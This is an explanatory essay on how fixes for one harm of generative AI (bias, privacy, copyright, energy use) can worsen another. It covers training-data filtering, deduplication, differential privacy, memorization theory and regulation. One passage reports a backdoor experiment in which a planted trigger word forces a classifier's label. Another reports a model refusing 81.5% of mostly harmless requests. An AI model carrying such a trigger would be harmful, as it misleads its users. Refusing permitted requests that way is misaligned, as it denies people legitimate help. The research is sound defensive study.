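# How fixing one harm of generative AI can worsen another: bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact

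## The four harms and how a generative model is made

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other media after training on a very large number of examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Text models repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most image models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the written request remains. A mitigation is a change to the data, the training, the model or the finished product that is meant to reduce one harm. For example, OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from an image generator's training data, but the generator then sometimes showed fewer women, according to the company's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*.

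### The four harms

Bias covers stereotyped output, unequal quality between groups, and groups that are missing altogether. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a guide for developers, lists stereotyping and erasure as harms of representation and gives a separate heading to systems that work worse for some people. The separation is useful because a model can avoid every stereotype and still serve some users badly. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that bilingual raters gave the smaller version of its text model 95 points out of 100 for translating English into Croatian, but 28 for translating it into the German dialect of St. Gallen. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) identifies a shortage of training examples from the group concerned as a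 common cause of such gaps.

Privacy harm can occur before a model exists, when a developer gathers personal data without consent, and again when the finished model outputs personal data. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measure this leakage using e-mails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company. They prompt a model with phrases such as "the email address of", followed by a name, add a few real pairs of names and addresses as a hint, and count how often the model completes the address correctly.

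Copyright questions arise at the same two points. Training involves copying works, often without a licence, and an output can be similar enough to a protected work to count as a copy. Whether unlicensed training is lawful varies by country. In the United States it depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

Environmental impact consists of the electricity used to train and run a model, the carbon emitted in generating that electricity, the water used to cool the machines, and the materials and energy used to make the hardware. This impact can't be determined from a model's output, because two models could give identical answers even if one uses ten times as much energy as the other.

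### A text model, from chips to retirement

Accounts of how a model is made start and stop at different points. Smith and colleagues count six stages, from formulating the problem to monitoring use. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann count eight, starting with the creation of the works that later become training data, which suits a copyright analysis. Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) summarize their scheme in *SoK*. Environmental accounting has to run from the manufacture of machines to their disposal. A life cycle that covers all four harms therefore includes hardware, data collection, filtering, training, fine-tuning, compression, deployment, use and retirement. A narrower one can hide burden-shifting, in which an impact falls at one stage because it has risen at another.

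Apertus is a convenient example because its makers, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, publish their data, code and weights. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the first release, which came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both models on a supercomputer, using up to 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs) for the larger one. Their energy estimate multiplies computing time by an assumed power draw, so it excludes the energy used to make the chips.

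Bias, privacy and copyright problems all enter a model through its training data. The Apertus team trained its model on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data was in languages other than English, which itself helps include groups that would otherwise be missing. Before training, the team used data filtering, which removes items by rule or by classifier. For copyright and consent, it checked which websites had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025 and deleted their pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed roughly 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. For privacy, it used pattern-matching rules to replace e-mail addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. For bias and abuse, it used classifiers to score documents in nine languages and dropped the worst-scoring 5% in each.

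All of these filters are limited. The privacy rules do not remove names, home addresses or medical details. The abuse classifiers do not cover about 1,800 of the languages. A website with no readable instruction is treated as available, although the lack of an instruction is not a licence.

During training, a model can also memorize particular examples, which means it stores them so that it can reproduce them or depends on them. Memorization affects both privacy and copyright, because the stored text may be a phone number or a page of a novel. Apertus was trained with the Goldfish objective, which leaves a random subset of tokens (about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion) out of the prediction task, so that the model is not trained to predict long passages in full. To test this, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, up to 128 times in the data. Verbatim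 recall stayed low even for the passages repeated most often. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a similar result for models of 70 and 405 billion weights, where recall fell to about the level for text outside the experiment's training set. The larger model's recall still rose slightly, probably because it had already memorized the same Wikipedia pages in earlier training, which the method does not undo.

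Differential privacy, unlike goldfish training, guarantees a limit on how much any one record can change the resulting model. Developers usually enforce this limit by capping each example's influence on a training step and adding random noise. Formally, if two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any given training result under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

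Electricity use also becomes large during training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming 4,096 processors ran for 90 days at 560 watts each. A thousand homes using 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year would together use the same amount in a year. The supercomputer runs on hydropower, and its cooling water returns to Lake Lugano, so the same training run elsewhere could have a much larger carbon and water footprint.

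Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. It can reduce bias, but the new examples can also bring new licence and privacy problems. Apertus's developers therefore checked licences again at this stage. Version 1.5, from October 2026, combined a large amount of additional training with new fine-tuning. On BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, the larger model's score rose from 68.6 to 80.5 and the smaller model's from 65.2 to 67.6 (higher is better). Xu and colleagues estimate that the main training runs for this version used 1.1 gigawatt-hours. That estimate excludes fine-tuning, evaluation and trial runs, where much of the work on safety and bias takes place. The computing time allocated to the whole project corresponds to about 5 gigawatt-hours.

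Version 1.5 also shows why opt-outs are hard to honour once a model has been trained. Suppose a newspaper opted out between the two releases. Its articles would disappear from the new training data, but version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.0, which had already learned from them. Developers can try to solve this problem with unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if they had never used certain data. They usually train the model further to suppress the unwanted material while trying to preserve its other abilities. OpenAI cites the difficulty of making a model forget as a reason to filter training data aggressively beforehand.

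Compression comes next, mostly to reduce cost and energy use. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, say four instead of sixteen, which saves memory and electricity but introduces rounding errors in the weights. The larger Apertus 1.5 model occupies 132 gigabytes, and four-bit storage would need about a quarter of that. Lower precision during training is a related but less dependable way to save. It sped up training of Apertus 1.0 by roughly 26%, but the model's prediction error jumped after some 300 billion tokens, and the team went back to the older format.

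At deployment, the Apertus team asks everyone who downloads the weights to accept a use policy, and it runs a channel for data-protection requests. Both depend on cooperation, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Once the model is in use, each answer consumes more electricity and may reproduce a stereotype or a memorized passage. When the model is retired, the hardware becomes waste, and copies of open weights remain on other people's machines with whatever they have memorized.

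### An image model

Image models pass through the same stages, but their data is filtered far more heavily. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that began as 2.9 billion pairs of images and captions and ended as 103.8 million. Most of the cuts had nothing to do with harm. The team dropped small images and those that scored low on a program rating visual appeal, leaving about 91 million of the more than 2.8 billion pairs in the two largest sources. It then deleted any image that at least one classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly identical items, removed about 7 million more. A blocklist of stock-photo sites and a search for watermarks removed nearly 6 million more, though Aubin and colleagues say that these two steps do not amount to legal clearance. This process is common, and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026)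 also describes deduplication followed by safety, appeal and watermark filters.

Bias and privacy problems remained after these steps. An automated audit of about 5 million images found that European and North American settings dominate, that very light and very dark skin tones are scarce, and that children and old people appear less often than other adults. Aubin and colleagues attribute the skew largely to the web sources, but an audit of the finished dataset alone cannot distinguish skew that came from the web from skew that the appeal filter added. A photographer's licence also does not show that the person in the photograph consented. Users can choose to exclude portraits by using the face counts supplied with the dataset.

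Preparing the data took about 175,000 GPU-hours. At the wattage assumed for Apertus, that would be roughly 0.1 gigawatt-hours, though the chips differ. Generating new captions by machine took 79% of the time, filtering by website, watermark and size took about 14%, and deduplication took only 2 to 3%. The team then trained a model of about 4 billion weights on the prepared data.

Fine-tuning an image model often means training a small add-on file that users trade online. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that someone could repeat copyrighted pictures many times in the fine-tuning data and upload an add-on that reproduces them. It tests defenses including deduplication and differential privacy. Other mitigations are added only to the finished product. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that made the people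 in generated images more diverse, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT, the chatbot through which users reach the image model.

### Conflict, synergy and lost usefulness

A conflict occurs when a mitigation for one harm measurably worsens another. A synergy occurs when it measurably reduces another as well. Meng and colleagues turn these ideas into a test. They score a model on each risk before and after a defense, five times each, and compute

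relative change = (mean after − mean before) / mean before × 100%.

A positive change counts as a conflict and a negative one as a synergy if a paired t-test, which checks whether a difference exceeds random variation, gives p < 0.05. Anything else is inconclusive. The study leaves small changes from very low starting points out of its totals, because a rise from 2 leaks in a hundred to 3 would count as a change of +50%. The five runs differ only in the random choices made while generating answers, so a significant result shows that one altered model behaves differently from its original, but not that the same defense would affect another model in the same way. The study's nine measures cover safety, fairness and privacy, but not copyright or energy.

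The more familiar side effect of a mitigation is that the model becomes less useful. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes this effect in ordinary quality filtering. An additional filter on properties such as brightness and image shape cut the model's score for rendering text from 0.52 to 0.12, and its developers abandoned the filter. The filter made the pictures worse but did not measurably increase any of the four harms. Meng and colleagues checked for a similar decline by giving their 18 purpose-built models a general knowledge test. Scores fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, so a broad loss of ability is unlikely to explain the shifts in risk that they measured.

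Refusals are harder to classify. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model refused 3.6% of a set of mostly harmless but suspicious-sounding requests after its first round of fine-tuning, and 81.5% after the later rounds. Meng and colleagues would count wrongful refusal as a safety risk. Treating it as lost usefulness is more natural, but it is also bias if the model mainly refuses questions from or about particular groups.

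One harm can also rise as another falls without the two being in conflict. Apertus's bias scores improved between versions, while the larger model's rate of toxic text on a multilingual test rose from 3.7% to 7.0%. So much else changed between the two versions that nobody can attribute the rise to a particular mitigation. Showing a conflict would require comparing two models that differ only in that mitigation.

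One mitigation can affect several harms because they all depend on the same data, weights and computing. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of DALL·E 2's training images by deduplicating them. A search over 50,000 prompts had turned up a few hundred copied training images before deduplication, and the same search found none afterwards. That helps both rights holders and people whose photographs were in the data. Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only images from websites whose crawler instructions they had on file would discard about 96% of one large web collection, while excluding only the sites that had opted out would discard about 2%. A rule adopted for copyright can thus determine which people and places appear in a model's training data. Harms are also linked through the weights. Solaiman and colleagues cite findings that privacy constraints and common compression techniques can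 both amplify bias. Computing time is shared too. The Apertus team trained its larger 1.5 model on half the planned number of tokens to free the machines for its next project, and time spent on filtering or bias tests comes out of the same allocation.

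## Why fixes conflict: shared causes or crude methods

Shared data, weights and computing make it easy for a fix for one harm to worsen another, but it is less clear whether such conflicts are unavoidable. One explanation is that they are, because a privacy fix, for example, works by removing the same property that lets a model serve rare groups well, and no engineering can change that. Another is that most models could still improve on two harms at once, and conflicts arise mainly because developers use crude methods. A developer has to choose which harm to accept if the conflict is unavoidable, but should look for a better method if the current one is crude.

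### Overfitting and memorization as common causes

Vasisht Duddu, Sebastian Szyller and N. Asokan (2024) give a systematic account of built-in conflicts in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*. They conjecture that a defense (their word for a mitigation) changes exposure to other risks by changing how far the model overfits or memorizes. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data, which is a property of the model as a whole. Memorization concerns one record at a time. For a classifier, a model that assigns labels, they measure it as

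mem = P(correct label, with the record in the training data) − P(correct label, with the record left out).

Suppose a classifier correctly names a photograph of a rare bird in 95% of training runs that include the photograph and in 10% of runs that leave it out. The memorization score, mem, is the difference, 0.85, and the model has evidently stored the answer instead of inferring it from photographs of other birds. Generative models tend to overfit little but still reproduce some training examples exactly, so memorization must explain most of this copying.

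The framework has eight factors that influence overfitting or memorization. One is the size of the dataset. A larger dataset is more likely to contain examples similar to new inputs, so the model overfits less. Another is the length of the distribution's tail. Most datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, and a model generally has to memorize a rare example if nothing else in the data resembles it. A third is capacity, the number of weights in the model. A larger model memorizes more, often with no loss of accuracy on new data, so a standard accuracy test can miss the extra privacy risk.

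Duddu and colleagues predict unstudied interactions by looking for a factor that links the defense to the risk. When the risk grows with that factor, they expect a conflict if the defense raises it and a synergy if the defense lowers it. For example, fairness training makes a model's outputs for different groups harder to tell apart, and attackers who try to reconstruct training records do better when those outputs differ. Duddu and colleagues therefore predicted that fairness training would make reconstruction harder, at least for records with few attributes, and report experiments that support this.

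Most of the interactions in their survey of earlier work are less desirable. Differential privacy widens the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups, and a smaller ε widens it further. Fairness training makes membership inference easier, so an outsider can more reliably tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This is probably because a model with too few minority examples to learn a general rule can equalize its error rates by memorizing some of those examples. The risk grows with the model's capacity.

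The survey reports that deleting outliers protects a model against deliberately corrupted data but can worsen privacy and bias. Models memorize these unusual records, but when researchers deleted the memorized ones and retrained, the new model memorized other records, which became more exposed than before. The deletion also increased discrimination, since a filter for unusual records tends to pick out minorities.

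These cases fit a common cause, but the framework organizes known results much better than it predicts new ones. Tail length is the only factor it lists for both differential privacy and discrimination. A longer tail makes differential privacy less effective and discrimination worse, so the prediction rule, taken literally, implies that differential privacy should reduce discrimination. In the surveyed experiments, differential privacy made discrimination worse. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions and let experts judge which factor dominates, but that flexibility makes the conjecture harder to refute. Most of their evidence also comes from classifiers.

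Two of the same researchers later helped test an interaction that the framework had left open, with mixed results. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) trained classifiers to withstand deliberately distorted inputs, then measured how well an attacker could infer a person's race from the outputs. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose from about 59% to 61%. On photographs of faces, it rose from 67% to 72% at one setting of the defense, but only to 68% at a stronger one. They could not tell whether the defense affects this risk, and they note that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the framework's factors.

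### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorization

A stronger argument for built-in conflicts comes from Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which proved that in a simplified classification task, every learning method that avoids memorizing rare examples loses accuracy as a result.

In Feldman's model, the data is a mixture of many types, such as a species of bird seen from a particular angle. The learner is not told in advance which types are common, and it often cannot predict a type's label without having seen an example. In any dataset, some types will appear exactly once. An example that appears once may belong to an uncommon type that will turn up again among new cases, which makes its label useful to memorize, or to a type so rare that it will probably never appear again. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorize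 the useless labels to get the benefit of the useful ones.

For singletons, the result has this form:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a type, given that it appeared exactly once among n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type, then

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

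α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of seeing a type exactly once, so the ratio, with its extra α in the numerator, is the average frequency of types seen once. The penalty is large when many types have a frequency near 1/n, and negligible when almost none do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 10,000 labelled photographs of clothing, drawn from a population in which common garments make up 75%. Another 20% consists of 2,000 uncommon garments, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The last 5% consists of 50,000 one-off costumes, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. Each uncommon garment has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the dataset, so roughly 736 of them do. Each one-off costume has about a 1% chance, which adds roughly 495. The dataset therefore holds about 1,231 of these singletons, and their average frequency τ₁ is about 0.00006.

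Suppose the model must memorize one example of a garment, and only one, to label it correctly. A model that memorizes no singletons will then make about 1,231 × 0.00006, or 7.4 percentage points, more errors on new photographs than one that memorizes them all. Nearly all of these extra errors are on the uncommon garments. Forgetting only the 495 costumes would add only about 0.05 points of error, which would make it an excellent privacy measure, but nobody can identify them because they look just like the other 736 singletons in the training data.

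Feldman's illustration uses 50,000 examples from a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons. The optimal error rate with ten labels is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

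Differential privacy is subject to this limit. Suppose a model would label an unfamiliar example correctly 10% of the time. Under the guarantee described earlier, training on that example can multiply this chance by at most e^ε, ignoring the small allowance δ. With ε = 1, the chance can rise to at most about 27%, so the model can't reliably learn the label from that one example. With ε = 8, the multiplier is almost 3,000, and the guarantee no longer prevents the model from memorizing the label. Feldman argues that compression and other ways of limiting memorization similarly reduce accuracy, especially for less common groups.

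Experiments with image classifiers agree with the theory. Feldman cites differentially private models that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the same models without privacy, and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8%. The examples that private models get wrong are mostly outliers or atypical. In later work, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang identified memorized examples in standard image datasets and found a mixture of mislabelled pictures and unusual but correctly labelled ones. Removing the memorized examples from the training data lowered accuracy significantly. They also found that deleting a single training picture sometimes made the model much worse at one similar-looking test picture, as the theory predicts.

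How far this carries over to generative models is uncertain. The theorem concerns labels, and a model can memorize that a strange-looking bird is a hoatzin without being able to reproduce the photograph. Feldman points to later work showing that, for some kinds of data, good predictions require memorizing information about whole examples. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear whether such results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization could help more broadly than Feldman's theoretical model implies, because a model that has memorized rare items can also combine them in ways it never saw in training.

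The theorem's claim that memorization is necessary applies only to examples that have few similar examples in the data. When an example has many, the model can infer its label from them, and memorizing it may be useless or even harmful.

### The Pareto frontier

The case for blaming crude methods starts from a distinction between what developers have achieved and what they could achieve. A design is on the Pareto frontier if no harm can be reduced further without increasing another. Consider four versions of an image model, again with invented numbers:

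| Version | Copied training images per 10,000 prompts | Gap in image quality between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 |
| B | 40 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 14 |
| D | 60 | 5 |

B, C and D are on the frontier of this small set because moving from any one of them to another reduces one harm and worsens the other. A is not on the frontier, since B and D are both better on both measures. If a developer starts with A and adopts a fix that produces C, copying falls sharply but the quality gap widens by two points. A before-and-after test would correctly record a conflict. But the developer could have reduced both harms by moving to B, so the conflict comes from the choice of fix and doesn't show that reducing one harm must worsen the other.

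The comparison only makes sense if the versions are about equally useful and cost about as much to run. Otherwise, a model that returns a blank square for every prompt would score well, because it copies nothing and treats every group alike. A frontier drawn from existing models is provisional, because a new method could beat all of them. Feldman's theorem, unusually, sets a limit for every possible method, though only within its simplified task.

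Some evidence suggests that real models have room to improve. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised the fairness and privacy scores of four language models at once by switching off selected weights, so none of the four had reached the point where improving one measure must worsen the other. Similarly, OpenAI reversed much of the skew caused by its DALL·E 2 content filter by giving more weight to some of the remaining images.

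### Deduplication

Deduplication is the best example of a fix with little apparent downside. OpenAI turned to it after noticing that early versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images. To search for copies, the team prompted the model with 50,000 captions from the training data and inspected by hand the outputs that most resembled the original images. Fewer than 1% of the captions produced copies, and almost all the copies were simple vector graphics. Every copied image had near-duplicates in the training data, which might, for example, show the same clock at different times.

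The obvious remedy was to keep one image from each group of near-duplicates. Comparing every pair in a dataset of hundreds of millions of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so the team sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and compared only those within a cluster. In a trial on a small part of the data, with 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicates. It missed the rest because the matching images were in different clusters. Starting the clustering from a different random sample moves the boundaries between clusters, so the team repeated the process five times and found 97%. If the clusters were of equal size, the five rounds would need only about one two-hundredth of the comparisons required to check every pair.

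The developers worried about losing almost a quarter of the dataset. The pictures of the clock might have led the model to memorize the clock, but they might also have taught it to show different times. So the developers trained two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated data. Human reviewers slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained on deduplicated data. The repeated search found no copies, even when the team compared each output with the whole training set. If the captions are a fair sample, finding no copies in 50,000 attempts implies a true rate below about 6 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

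This controlled comparison supports the idea that some harm comes from careless data preparation. But privacy and copyright both improved because copying had harmed both, so the result is little evidence about harms whose fixes conflict. OpenAI compared the two models on copying and human preference, but not on bias. Deduplication may not have saved electricity either, because a smaller dataset reduces the energy used in training only if the developer also shortens the training.

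OpenAI notes that other researchers found duplication to be strongly associated with memorization in large language models too, and Duddu and colleagues name duplicates and large model capacity as influences on verbatim copying in both text and image models. This association helps identify which passages a model is likely to copy, but it does not by itself show that a language model trained on deduplicated text is equally good at everything else. OpenAI tested that for images by comparing paired models. Deduplicating text also leaves some repetition in place. If fifty web pages mention someone's home address in fifty different sentences, a search for matching passages will keep them all.

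Repetition also weakens differential privacy, so deduplication can strengthen its protection. The guarantee covers one record. If the same text appears in k records, the limit on its total influence grows from e^ε to e^(kε), again ignoring δ. With ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7 for one copy and about 22,000 for ten.

Waheed and colleagues observed a related effect in a language model with three billion weights. They planted a nonsense word in some of the 67,349 training sentences for a sentiment classifier, always with the same label, so that the word would later trigger that label. With 67 planted sentences, it did so 98.9% of the time in an unprotected model and 2.0% of the time in one trained with differential privacy at ε = 1. With 3,367 planted sentences, it did so 98.6% of the time even in the protected model. The private training also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 6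 to 8 points. Limiting the influence of any one record offers little protection when thousands of records teach the model the same thing. Much the same applies to repeated passages, although they share a whole text rather than a word and a label.

This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which explains why a model may need to memorize examples that appear only once. Deduplication removes the memorization of examples that appear many times, where the model gains little from storing each copy. Whether a harm can be avoided may therefore depend on how often the material appears in the training data. Deduplication should help to protect a famous photograph or a widely quoted page of a novel, because copies appear all over the web, but it does nothing for a private person's medical history, which may appear only once.

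### Do fairness and privacy share neurons?

Another argument that the conflicts are built in draws on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons because some neurons help represent several unrelated concepts. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number from the text so far and uses it to scale a fixed contribution to the model's running state. Qian and colleagues use the hypothesis to explain why fine-tuning for privacy made their models less fair. They argue that if some neurons are involved in both privacy and fairness, adjusting them for one will disturb the other.

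Recent work makes this version of the explanation less plausible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another model have a single or clearly dominant role, though some have mixed roles.

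But a fix can also have side effects through a neuron whose output has one clear meaning, if unrelated tasks use that output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would pass their test because it contributes only one concept at a time, but a developer who suppressed it to make the model less helpful to hackers could also damage an answer about the Bible.

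Fairness and privacy may be related. Qian and colleagues score a model on whether it avoids biased answers and refuses to disclose personal information. A neuron that helps the model decline a request could serve both purposes while representing a single concept. Qian and colleagues also use "neuron" to mean an individual entry in the model's weight matrices, whereas a neuron in the usual sense has many weights. They selected weights to which the model's performance was sensitive on both fairness and privacy examples, and they included weights in the attention layers, which move information between words. Some weights could therefore matter for both tasks even if almost every neuron represents only one concept.

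Overlap could also arise among groups of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. With so many neurons active at a time, two tasks can easily share some. Overlap might also occur in the running state that passes between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many concepts into limited space there because there is more need for it.

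The neuron studies are evidence against the claim that fairness and privacy conflict because networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons. They don't rule out shared weights, shared concepts or interference elsewhere in the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired, so privacy training could plausibly affect other behaviour. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a model for privacy, restoring the neurons that changed the most, and checking whether fairness recovers while privacy holds.

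### What each explanation predicts

If conflicts between fixes have a shared cause, different fixes for the same harm should have similar side effects when they reduce that harm by the same amount and leave the model equally useful. Suppose a developer halves a model's leakage of personal data by filtering, by differential privacy and by unlearning, each applied separately. If all three methods harm minority users to a similar degree, that supports a shared cause. If one method leaves those users unaffected, the conflict came from the other two methods. Comparing one protected model with its unprotected original can't show whether a shared cause or a crude method is responsible, because either could produce the conflict.

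Under Feldman's argument, the losses should also fall mostly on people, dialects and subjects with few training examples, and grow as the protection gets stricter. Crude methods, however, could harm anyone, depending on what they get wrong. A filter that mistakes swimwear for pornography will remove many pictures of women even if women are as common in the data as men. A more accurate filter would remove fewer of these pictures with no loss of protection.

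The explanations also imply different results from collecting more data. If accuracy for a small group depends on memorizing a few examples, adding many varied examples from that group, with consent, should narrow the accuracy gap between a private model and an ordinary one. The model could learn general patterns instead of individual cases. If a badly designed fix causes the gap, extra data may make little difference until someone changes the fix.

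## What to do about it: separate rules, joint weighing or smaller systems

When reducing one harm unavoidably worsens another, people disagree about who should choose which harm to accept, and whether the law should allow some of these trade-offs at all. Some want a firm duty for each harm, which nobody may trade off against the others. Others want developers and regulators to weigh the harms together. A third group would avoid much of the problem by building smaller systems and using them less.

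### A firm duty for each harm

European law comes close to this view. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, equal treatment and intellectual property in separate articles, and it requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. The EU's data-protection authorities said jointly in 2014 that people's rights over their data should be just as strong when the processing carries little risk. Access Now, a digital-rights group, argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI "on the basis of rights, not risks". Thousands of authors and artists made the same kind of claim about consent in October 2024, when they signed a statement that unlicensed use of creative works for AI training "must not be permitted". On this view, a company whose chatbot reveals someone's phone number has wronged that person, even if the chatbot treats minorities unusually well.

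Separate duties are also easier to enforce. An inspector can check a ban on training on opted-out websites by comparing the list of training pages with the list of opt-outs. To enforce a duty to strike the best overall balance, the inspector has to measure bias, leakage, copying and energy use, and then argue with the developer about how much each should count.

A statutory duty is harder to drop than voluntary guidance when politics change, because removing it would take a vote in the legislature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on weighing the risks of AI. According to a notice now above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revised guidance may do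 little to prompt companies that rely on it to consider carbon or bias.

Economics also seems to offer some support for separate rules. In *Targets and Instruments*, Botman, an official of the International Monetary Fund, credits the economist Jan Tinbergen with the insight that "there must be one instrument per target". For example, a central bank that wants both low inflation and a stable financial system can't count on getting both by moving one interest rate. By the same reasoning, a regulator who wants to reduce four harms needs at least four rules.

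But Tinbergen's rule is about how many instruments a government needs, and it doesn't follow that each can be set without looking at the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator wants a model to leak 30 fewer personal records in a standard test and to narrow its accuracy gap between groups by 6 points. Each step of stricter privacy training (p) prevents 10 leaks but widens the gap by 2 points. Each batch of extra data from poorly served groups (d) narrows the gap by 4 points but adds 5 leaks. Meeting both targets means solving

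10p − 5d = 30

4d − 2p = 6

The solution is p = 5 and d = 4. Suppose a privacy office and an equality office each choose their own instrument and ignore the other's. The privacy office requires 3 steps, because 3 × 10 = 30, and the equality office requires 1.5 batches, because 1.5 × 4 = 6. Leaks then fall by only 22.5, and the gap does not narrow.

Even if the two offices never meet, p and d will still climb towards 5 and 4 if each office keeps retesting the model and tightening its own rule until the model meets its target. So separate duties can work even when fixes interfere, as long as each duty sets a result for the finished model and someone rechecks that result after any other change. A duty that only prescribes a method, such as three steps of privacy training, doesn't protect against this interference.

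Even with enough instruments, it may be impossible to meet both targets. If each batch of data added 20 leaks instead of 5, two steps of privacy training would exactly cancel one batch of data on both measures, and no combination would meet both targets. The two offices would keep tightening their rules indefinitely. A built-in conflict would look much like this to a regulator, and someone would have to relax one of the targets.

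The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on a right if they are necessary and proportionate and leave its essence intact. This involves some weighing, but whoever wants to limit the right has to justify it. The approach seems to suit privacy, equal treatment and authors' rights. It works less well for environmental harm, which the Charter treats as a matter for EU policy and not as an individual right. No individual can refuse consent to a tonne of carbon, and legislators who want to cap emissions have to weigh costs and benefits to set the limit.

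### Weighing the harms together

Environmental engineers have long dealt with burden-shifting. They look for it with life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. The European Space Agency's *Life cycle assessment* (2012) describes avoiding burden-shifting as the method's key aim. The international standard ISO 14040 sets out the method's principles, and ISO 14044 gives the detailed requirements. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2023), a draft national standard identical to ISO 14040, explains that covering every stage lets an analyst identify, and possibly avoid, a burden that has moved from one stage to another.

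Suppose a company replaces its processors every two years because each new generation uses less electricity. Its measured electricity use will fall. But according to research cited in *Environmental Slow AI* (Utz, 2026), making the hardware causes most of the toxic pollution and resource depletion in generative AI's life cycle, so frequent replacement could worsen both. A life-cycle assessment would show this, but it would not normally show that a copyright filter had made a model more biased. Social and economic effects are usually outside the scope of ISO 14040, although the standard says the same approach can be applied to them.

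John Graham and Jonathan Wiener made a similar argument about health and safety rules in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), which collects case studies of efforts to reduce one risk that created others. They call the risk a rule aims to reduce the "target risk" and a risk the rule creates a "countervailing risk". Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) gives the example of passenger-side airbags in American cars, which had saved 164 lives by 1997 but had killed 32 children. Making the airbags less powerful would save some children but lose some adults, while a "smart" airbag could save more of both.

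Wiener plots these options on a frontier much like the Pareto frontier, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. Weaker airbags are a move along the frontier, while smart airbags push it outwards. Wiener calls the second kind of change "risk-superior" and says regulators should look for it in the long run, since it does not require anyone to choose between protecting adults and protecting children.

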